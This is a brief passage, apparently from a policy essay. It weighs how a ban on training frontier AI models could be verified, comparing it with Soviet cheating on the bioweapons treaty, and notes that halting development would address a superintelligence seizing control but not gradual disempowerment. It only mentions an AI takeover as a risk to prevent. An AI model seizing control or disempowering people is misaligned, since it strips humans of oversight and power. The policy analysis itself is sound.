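A permanent ban would need international inspection. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. Training a leading AI model is easier to detect than making biological weapons, because it takes huge data centres and chips that only a few companies can make. It would become harder to detect if better software let developers train one with far fewer chips.

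Stopping the development of new models would do most to prevent a superintelligence from seizing control, because nobody would build one. It would do much less to prevent gradual disempowerment, which could continue for years as companies and governments found more uses for existing models. To prevent that, countries would have to decide which powers people must keep, and they could start before any agreement to slow AI.
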